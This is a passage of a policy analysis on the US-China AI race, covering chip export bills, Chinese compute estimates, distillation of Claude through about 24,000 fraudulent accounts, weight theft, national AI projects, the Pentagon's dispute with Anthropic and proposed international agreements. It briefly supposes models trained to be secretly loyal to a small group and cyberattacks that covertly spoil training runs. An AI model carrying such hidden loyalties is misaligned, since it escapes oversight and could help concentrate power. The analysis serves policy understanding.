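Congress is close to putting stricter controls into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8. The bill includes the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts and is expected to pass Congress within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. As of December 9, none of the three acts was law.

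The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress would also get 30 days to block such licences.

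The **Chip Security Act** targets smuggling. A June draft from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms in exported chips, such as a way to verify where they are. For example, a server at a known location can send the chip a coded message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

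The **MATCH Act** covers chipmaking machines. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to those companies' products, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the bill to let ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

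Support in Congress is broad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Overwatch by 42 votes to 2 and Chip Security by 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The White House was the main opponent in August, when Semafor reported that it was against all three bills.

### How many chips China has

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected public records of 500 large AI systems. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined computing power and China about 15 percent. But the records covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners had good reason to hide systems that used restricted chips.

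Estimates of China's supply of AI chips are rough and come from different years. The table converts them to H100 equivalents using each chip's computing speed, on the assumption that Nvidia's licensed sales were all H200s at $30,000 each and that most smuggled chips were H100-class.

| Source of chips | Estimate | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips | about 380,000 |
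| Nvidia's licensed sales in one quarter of 2026 | $2.4 billion | about 80,000 |
| Smuggling in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | about 140,000 |

The Foundation for American Innovation, which campaigns for the MATCH Act, cites reports that Huawei's chip output, adjusted for quality, is less than 1 percent of the output of American-designed chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to grow.

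The smuggling estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. Its range is wide because successful smugglers leave few traces. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled a Singapore chip-diversion case involving the company Megaspeed.

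These quantities are small compared with American supply but large enough for a few big training runs. If China put a whole year of Huawei's output into one cluster, and the chips worked together as well as Nvidia's do, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about eight days. Chip controls therefore cannot keep a determined government from training one large model, but they do limit how many developers can train one, how many experiments each can run and how many customers each can serve.

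### How far controls have lengthened the lag

In his June essay, Amodei called chip controls "a major contributor" to the American lead. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from such controls, so its view needs independent support.

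Chinese models' lag behind American ones has not visibly grown since the controls began. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 by Epoch's measure, and most later estimates are no higher. This is only weak evidence that the controls fail, because Chinese developers could buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s after that, and could rent or smuggle better chips throughout. The lag might also have disappeared without the controls.

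In the earlier equation for copying, the gap settles at (*v* − *u*)/*k*, where *v* is the leader's speed, *u* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *k* is the ease of copying. Suppose China is eight months behind and gets half its speed from copying. By Greenblatt's formula, halving its research compute would slow its own research by 27 percent. The table shows where the gap would settle.

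| China's research compute | Copying as easy as now | Copying half as easy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 16 months |
| Halved | 10 months | 20 months |
| Cut to a fifth | 12 months | 24 months |

In this example, chip controls achieve more when copying is harder. Halving China's research compute adds two months to the lag if copying stays as easy as it is now, four months if it becomes half as easy, and one month if it becomes twice as easy. Even if China did no research of its own, easy copying would hold the lag to 16 months. The formula probably understates the value of chips, because it covers better algorithms but not larger training runs. If China copied nothing, any lasting disadvantage in chips would make the gap grow without limit. The gap has stayed at several months despite a large disadvantage in chips, so either copying helps a lot or chips matter less than supporters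 of controls believe.

### DeepSeek and the case against controls

Opponents argue that export controls push China to make its own chips and to use its existing chips more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is their best example. Its final training run used 2,048 H800s for about two months and would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, took about eleven times as much computing power and did worse on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

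The export controls did lead to better engineering at DeepSeek, where some of the savings were a direct response to the H800's slow connections. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication, and they limited the number of machines that had to exchange data about any one token.

DeepSeek still needed chips, though. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. Its $5.6 million cost figure also left out earlier research and failed experiments. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could use them on far more chips. Amodei disagreed with the critics, writing that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk).

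DeepSeek is also a poor test of strict controls, because it used the H800, which Nvidia designed to be legal under the first version of the rules. A better test would be a Chinese model that matched the frontier after several years without good foreign chips. No such model exists yet, because Chinese developers have smuggled and rented those chips.

The argument about domestic chips is stronger over a longer period. Every Nvidia chip that China cannot buy is a possible sale for Huawei, which can spend the money on better designs. Huang told an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". But Beijing turned down most of the H200s it was allowed to buy. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. If so, China would be replacing Nvidia even without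 American controls.

Selling H200s to China would slow Huawei down if Huawei lacks customers. If it instead lacks the machines to make more chips, extra demand cannot raise its output much, and the MATCH Act would do more than a ban on chip sales to keep China behind. Huawei more likely lacks machines, given its small output, although Chinese toolmakers could eventually supply them.

### Copying a model through its answers

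A rival can distil a closed model using only the model's answers to many questions. Distillation works best for skills where the answers show how to solve the problem, such as mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) by improving an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. After training instead on answers from the much larger R1, it solved 73 percent. Distillation is thus an inexpensive way to catch up, but DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

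The most detailed public account of distillation on a large scale is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | 
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

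When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, the whole operation would have cost about $1.2 million, far less than developing the same skills independently. DeepSeek's share comes to under a billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion in V3's training data. That much data could have improved particular skills, but it cannot explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

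The evidence that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models is more disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of distillation, and a lawmaker repeated the charge as fact at a House hearing that June (U.S. Congress, 2025). DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Developers have responded by making access harder. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and asks some business customers for identification. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use and shares what it finds with other developers. In September 2025 it also stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. Such measures can deprive honest customers of information or make them prove who they are, and a rival can still conceal its identity by buying through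 resellers. Holding a model back entirely, as with Mythos Preview, is the most effective defence, but the developer then gives up most of the income from it.

The US government has done less about distillation than about chips. Congress has held hearings, but the three bills cover hardware. A ban on selling model access to Chinese companies would be simple to write, but developers would have to enforce it by finding the same false accounts they already look for.

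### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could download in a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit per second. Developers can slow such a theft by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to attacking the hardware. They thought no developer could yet put in place the defences needed to stop the most capable states. No public case shows that China has stolen a frontier model's weights, but in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

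Stealing the leader's model closes the gap only temporarily. The thief doesn't get the leader's staff, methods or next model, so it starts to fall behind again unless it can keep stealing new models. It also needs chips to run the stolen model, so chip controls reduce the value of theft. With recursive self-improvement, catching up even briefly could matter much more, because the stolen model could do AI research for the thief.

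Export controls on model weights have loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration added rules on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, and BIS formally removed that control category in November 2026. The change affects companies that want to run their models in foreign data centres. It doesn't affect theft by spies, because they would have taken the weights without seeking a licence.

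### Whether slowing American developers slows China

Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer good algorithms and models to steal. This responds to the political objection that national rules give China the lead.

In the copying equation, the claim is correct up to a point. A follower's speed is *u* + *kG*, where *u* is the speed of its own research, so as the gap *G* shrinks, copying adds less and the follower slows down. The follower stays behind if the leader's reduced speed is still greater than *u*, but overtakes the leader if it is less.

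The table starts from an eight-month lag and shows what happens when only American developers slow down.

| Share of China's speed from its own research | US slows by a quarter | US slows by half | US stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | lag settles at 7 months | lag settles at 5 months | China catches up after 15 months |
| 50% | lag settles at 5 months | lag shrinks towards zero | after 11 months |
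| 75% | lag shrinks towards zero | China catches up after 22 months | after 9 months |
| 100% | after 32 months | after 16 months | after 8 months |

If China depends heavily on copying, the United States can therefore slow down moderately without losing its lead. A long pause would eventually lose the lead however much China copies, as long as China does some research of its own. Nobody knows which row is right. Anthropic's figures show that copying is common, but not how much slower Chinese developers would be without it, and their dependence on copying probably varies by company.

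The equation leaves out several things that would help China. Unused American algorithms could accumulate, as they could under a ceiling, and give thieves more to steal. China could also spend more on research once it saw a chance to lead. But a slowdown might give American developers time to improve their security, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model. Copying would then become harder as well as less useful.

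Chip controls let the United States slow down further without losing its lead. If half of China's speed comes from its own research, the United States can slow to just above half speed without China overtaking it. If controls also halved China's research compute, that limit would fall to 37 percent of full speed. This supports Amodei's proposal to combine pacing at home with tighter controls abroad. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei asks Congress for the three chip bills for that purpose. The order of the two policies matters because a slowdown takes effect at once, while controls on chipmaking machines may take years to reduce the number of chips China has.

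### A country's lead and a company's lead

Chip controls help every American developer against every Chinese one and leave the ranking among American developers largely unchanged. They may even narrow the gaps between American developers. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China go to other buyers, and a trailing developer that is short of chips gains more from them than a leader that already has plenty, provided it can pay.

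Defences against distillation can protect a country's lead or a single developer's. A ban on Chinese-owned customers protects the country's lead. A developer that hides its model's reasoning or keeps the model in-house also holds back American followers, which extends its own lead. Better security for weights has the same effect because it keeps out domestic thieves as well as foreign ones. To protect the national lead without strengthening one company, a government could require the same security from all frontier developers and pay part of the cost for the smaller ones.

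In Bostrom's argument, a developer's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends on its lead over the nearest follower. For the leading American company, that follower is usually another American company. Even if export controls put China two years behind, no American company would be any further ahead of its closest rival. The United States as a whole would have a longer lead, but its government could use that lead only if it could direct the companies that hold it.

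## State projects, mergers and orders aimed at one developer

A government can also pick the leader by merging developers into one project, favouring one of them or shutting one out. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If the government merged all the American companies, the new project's nearest rival would be the Chinese developer. The leader's margin would immediately grow from two months to eight, even if development did not speed up.

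### Proposals for a national project

The best-known prediction of such a project is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, according to a summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence and that security agencies would step in as the race intensified. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

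The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives security as the main reason for government involvement and says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. But it warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

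The US government had announced no such project by early December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's deadline had not passed. Security agencies have become more involved, as he expected, but they have worked through private companies. His warning about leaks is harder to check because successful thieves would keep their thefts secret.

A national project would pool the companies' chips, staff and secrets, and the secrets could matter most. In the earlier ceiling example, company B had a fifth of company A's computing power but methods three times as efficient. If they merged, B's chips would make A's largest run 20 percent bigger, and B's methods would triple the run's effective computing power.

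### What merging computing power would add

Pooling chips would, by itself, help a merged project less than the total number of chips suggests. Suppose three American companies have 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 advanced chips. A merged project would have a million, twice as many as the largest company. If the value of the largest training run grows elevenfold a year, as in the ceiling example, this doubling would be a one-time gain of about three and a half months of progress.

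The project also has twice as many chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes software progress 1.4 times as fast if useful research labour stays the same, and twice as fast if it doubles too. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, as Davidson guessed, overall progress is 1.2 or 1.5 times as fast. The table shows the project's lead, in months of progress at the old pace, over a Chinese developer that starts eight months behind and learns nothing from the project.

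| | No merger | Chips double | Chips and useful labour double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Overall speed | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Lead after the first full-size training run | 8 months | 11.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Lead a year later | 8 months | 14 months | 17.5 months |

This calculation leaves out most of what makes mergers difficult. The companies use many of their chips to serve customers, so the project could use all one million only by cutting those customers off and losing the revenue. Google's chips also need different software from Nvidia's, and data centres hundreds of kilometres apart cannot train one model as easily as a single site can. If reorganising took three and a half months of work, it would cancel the gain from the larger training run.

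A big government project would probably also have more bureaucracy. Losing a sixth of its speed would cancel the faster progress in the middle column, and losing a third would cancel it in the last column. Some researchers might quit rather than work for the state. The project might also try only one method, whereas three separate companies can try different ones and copy whichever works.

If China responded by merging its own developers and doubling its leader's resources, the American lead would stay at eight months.

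### Racing, theft and the concentration of power

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, argues that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and a government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

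A US government project could ease or intensify the race with China. A longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable. But a government that set up the project to beat China might find it politically hard to use that time. China might also speed up, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

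A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies and could get the government's best protection. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Because it would hold every company's methods, one well-placed spy could steal them all. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that China would make a greater effort to steal them. Merging might therefore protect dangerous models better against weaker thieves than against China.

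Forethought's main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing developers have to sell good models to keep their customers, so the public gets access to models close to the best. A single project could keep its best models for itself and the officials who control it. Fewer outside experts would also be able to discover that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to a small group. Forethought thinks this would make a coup easier.

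The paper tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good, though it describes the question as very uncertain. That conclusion depends partly on an estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk much higher could reach the opposite conclusion, because every extra project is another chance to build a system that nobody can control.

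Forethought also suggests ways to get some of the benefits with less danger. A national project could do only pretraining and safety testing, and give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they would adapt and sell. Alternatively, the government could keep the companies separate but make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, that would limit the lead to between 11 and 12 months. No American company is that far ahead of the others today, so the rule would change little at first. But it limits the capability gap rather than the time lag, so it would still work if recursive self-improvement made each month of lead more valuable.

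Forethought argues that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can split the market and both make money. Rising training costs would then not make a merger inevitable, as some people think they do. As in Fudenberg's patent races, a follower has a reason to quit only when the prize is too small to share.

### Contracts, building sites and promises to help

Governments already favour some developers in smaller ways. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years and offered OpenAI, Google and xAI the same amount. Equal awards don't change the order of the companies. Even if only one had received the money, $100 million a year would not pay for the roughly $140 million of computing power needed for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP.

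Security clearance may be worth more. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most leads in AI are shorter than that, so a newcomer with the best model might lose its lead before it could do any classified work.

Land and electricity affect research more directly. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and power plants. A grid connection can take years, and a company without one has to leave chips idle. A site that doubled a developer's usable computing power would give it the same three and a half months as the merger above. An agency that awards such sites at its own discretion can therefore influence which developer leads without regulating anything.

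If a government instead pays for safety research and publishes it, followers gain the most because they tend to have smaller safety teams. They could meet the same standards at lower cost, which would narrow the leader's advantage under any rule that rewards good safety evidence.

Developers can also promise to help one another. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The pledge amounts to a promise to merge voluntarily, since the leader would gain OpenAI's help and lose a rival.

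In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a pledge would make the race safer by reducing enmity. In the earlier example, the leader's risk of disaster would fall from 70 percent to zero if enmity fell from 1 to 0.3, provided its rivals' feelings had really changed.

The trigger fits today's race badly, however. In 2018 it was easy to imagine one project pulling clearly ahead. When developers are only a few months apart, any company with an even chance of success within two years has rivals with almost the same chance, and each can argue that the others should stop. OpenAI also decides for itself which projects count as safety-conscious. Its investors have put in enormous sums since 2018 and would not be happy to see that money used to help a competitor.

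Mergers between frontier developers have been rare. Google combined its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, in 2023, but it already owned both. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, according to press reports, the board proposed a merger with Anthropic and Amodei declined. A merger of two leading companies would have to satisfy competition law.

### The Pentagon's orders against Anthropic

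The clearest case of a government acting against one developer began as a contract dispute. Anthropic let the US military use Claude for most purposes, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category Congress created mainly to deal with foreign sabotage, or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

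Anthropic refused. The government then took four actions, which differed greatly in how much they covered.

| Action | What it required | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive | every federal agency stops using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's directive | military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and ruled in August that he had no authority for it |
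| Designation under a procurement law known as Section 3252 | no Anthropic products in national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law | no Claude in the department's systems, including through its contractors | the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, the memo's author wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

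The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, applied a different law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed, and the majority held that motives do not matter. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military will need new versions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deceptive acts, not limits that a supplier states openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

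On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop. The court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

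Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost military business to its rivals. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

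The dispute has not visibly affected Anthropic's competitive position. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen, and Artificial Analysis ranked its newest model first in November. But Lin blocked the broadest orders within four weeks, so this shows only that a leader can withstand the loss of some government contracts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred corporate customers had already contacted it, worried about them.

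Hegseth's directive could have done much more damage than that. Amazon and Google, both military contractors, provide Anthropic with computing power, and the directive, read literally, required them to stop. Losing that computing power could have ended Anthropic's lead faster than any ceiling or waiting period, and every other developer would have moved up a place without improving its models.

### The National Security Agency's requests

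The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on December 3, some weeks after it was made, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

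VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they might with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

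The NSA disputed these accounts on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the request itself.

If the companies did pause, their overall leads would hardly change, because the request covers one narrow field and they could keep improving their models in every other. Within cryptography, a pause would hold back the developers that were furthest ahead, while foreign developers could continue. The NSA would also gain, since it would know the most about what the companies had found.

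VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If that is accurate, the United States already has a kind of licensing, without a law, published criteria or a way to appeal. American developers are at most a few months apart, so holding back one company's model for two months could change who leads. Outsiders could not tell whether the agency had found a real danger or had favoured a rival. VandeHei considers the government's cooperation with the companies smart and proactive.

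### Whether a state's lead is harder to contest

A leading company can lose customers, employees and investors to a rival. A state that backs one developer can prevent many of these losses. It can classify research so that staff cannot take it to a competitor, give the best sites to its own project, and exclude other companies from government work. Courts may also hesitate to interfere. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war. Anyone who challenged a national project in court would probably face the same comparison.

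In the extreme case of nuclear technology, state backing made the US government's lead almost impossible for American companies to contest. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of the materials for making bombs, and companies could not own reactors until 1954. State backing did not protect the lead from foreign rivals for long. The Soviet Union caught up in 1949, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project.

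Supporters of a national project reply that somebody will control very powerful AI, and a government is more accountable than a company. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off a project's money, and judges can review what officials do, but nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive. Market pressure would also do little to restrain a company that already had a decisive strategic advantage. They see private control of such a system as the danger, and think a national project would at least bring the system under the constitution.

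This argument is weaker if the project is secret. In 1943, Harry Truman was leading a Senate committee that investigated waste in the war effort, and he dropped his questions about the Manhattan Project when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Members of Congress who did not know what a national AI project could do would have the same trouble overseeing it.

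The Anthropic case is evidence that courts can at least partly restrain a government that acts against a developer. The check worked because a separate company had the money to sue, experts who could rebut the Pentagon's technical claims, and a reason to make the dispute public. If the same people had worked for a national project, an order to drop the two restrictions would have been an instruction from their employer. A government that wanted both a national project and real oversight would need to keep some outside companies close enough to the frontier to understand the project's work. It would also need to give inspectors access and the right to report to Congress.

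## International agreements and secret projects

An agreement that binds every serious developer lets the leader slow down without losing the lead. In the earlier formula for a leader's choice, a delay is worthwhile if the risk *q* of losing the lead is below *g*/(*p* − *r* + *g*). If nobody can overtake the leader, *q* is zero, and any delay that makes AI even slightly safer is worthwhile.

Someone could still cheat, however, so *q* becomes the chance that a cheater wins. Suppose an agreement allows ten years of safety work and raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 95 percent, but a win by a secret project would have only a 40 percent chance of ending well. The agreement is worth having if *q* is below 27 percent. Governments would therefore worry less about who has the best public model and more about secret projects.

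States in an agreement would also worry about *breakout*, which means leaving the agreement, openly or in secret, to build AI beyond its limits. Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea. They wanted Iran to need a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough material for a bomb. An agreement deters breakout only if other states can notice it and respond in time. A state can shorten its breakout time without breaking any rule by buying permitted chips and training engineers.

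### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

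| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | banned |

Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Both thresholds are far below the computation used to train today's frontier models. Nobody could legally repeat even DeepSeek-V3's training run, which used more than three times the computation allowed by the upper limit.

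The coalition would also ban research into better general AI methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so after two years, two chips could do what 16 do now. They dislike restricting research but think that without such limits, home computers would eventually become dangerous. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

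The leader would keep its advantage in existing models under the ban, because companies could continue running them and a follower could not legally train anything to match them. Even so, the draft lists the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks, because the United States would give up the chance to extend it. If the research ban failed and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a follower could match a 10^26 FLOP model within the legal limit after about four years.

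The draft mainly controls training, and that focus has become dated. Scher and colleagues warned that governments would also have to control how companies run models once AI could substantially automate AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to that point, if not already there. A leading developer that kept its best model while the ban was in force would also keep the best automated researcher, so inspectors would have to monitor what that model was working on.

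Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposes letting development continue under joint control. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends the deal but does not expect governments to adopt it.

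Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the scenario's text, so he is not an independent judge of it.

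Plan A deliberately closes the existing lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world in which all AI research is public and dozens of companies reach the frontier. Alexander thinks China would accept an "enforced tie" because it is losing the race. The United States would give up more than China. The AI Futures Project considers this a small sacrifice because it does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to use whatever lead it had to slow down. Amodei would consider it a larger sacrifice because he wants to use the American lead to gain time for safety.

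Even if the United States and China had equally good models, the country with more chips could run more copies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. At that ratio, Americans could run about seven times as many copies. In a related example from Alexander, if AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Plan A would confine such growth to zones that all sides monitor. Monitoring would reveal dangerous projects, but it would not make the two economies equal.

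Public research has a similar drawback. It stops companies from building a secret lead, but it also gives a hidden project access to everyone's methods. In the scenario, the two governments therefore try to get most progress from larger training runs, which a small hidden cluster cannot copy. If the deal collapsed, dozens of companies would be close to superintelligence instead of a few. To discourage a collapse, each side would put its newest computers where the other could destroy them, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".

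### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely more on threats than on a treaty to deter bids for AI dominance. They argue that any such bid already faces the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A rival might begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that covertly spoil training runs, and finally attack power plants or data centres. To keep this from escalating into war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

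Under MAIM, a state can build any AI its rivals tolerate. The threat of sabotage limits the size of a lead more than it limits capability. A leader could keep a lead of a few months, but not one that began to look large enough for it to dominate.

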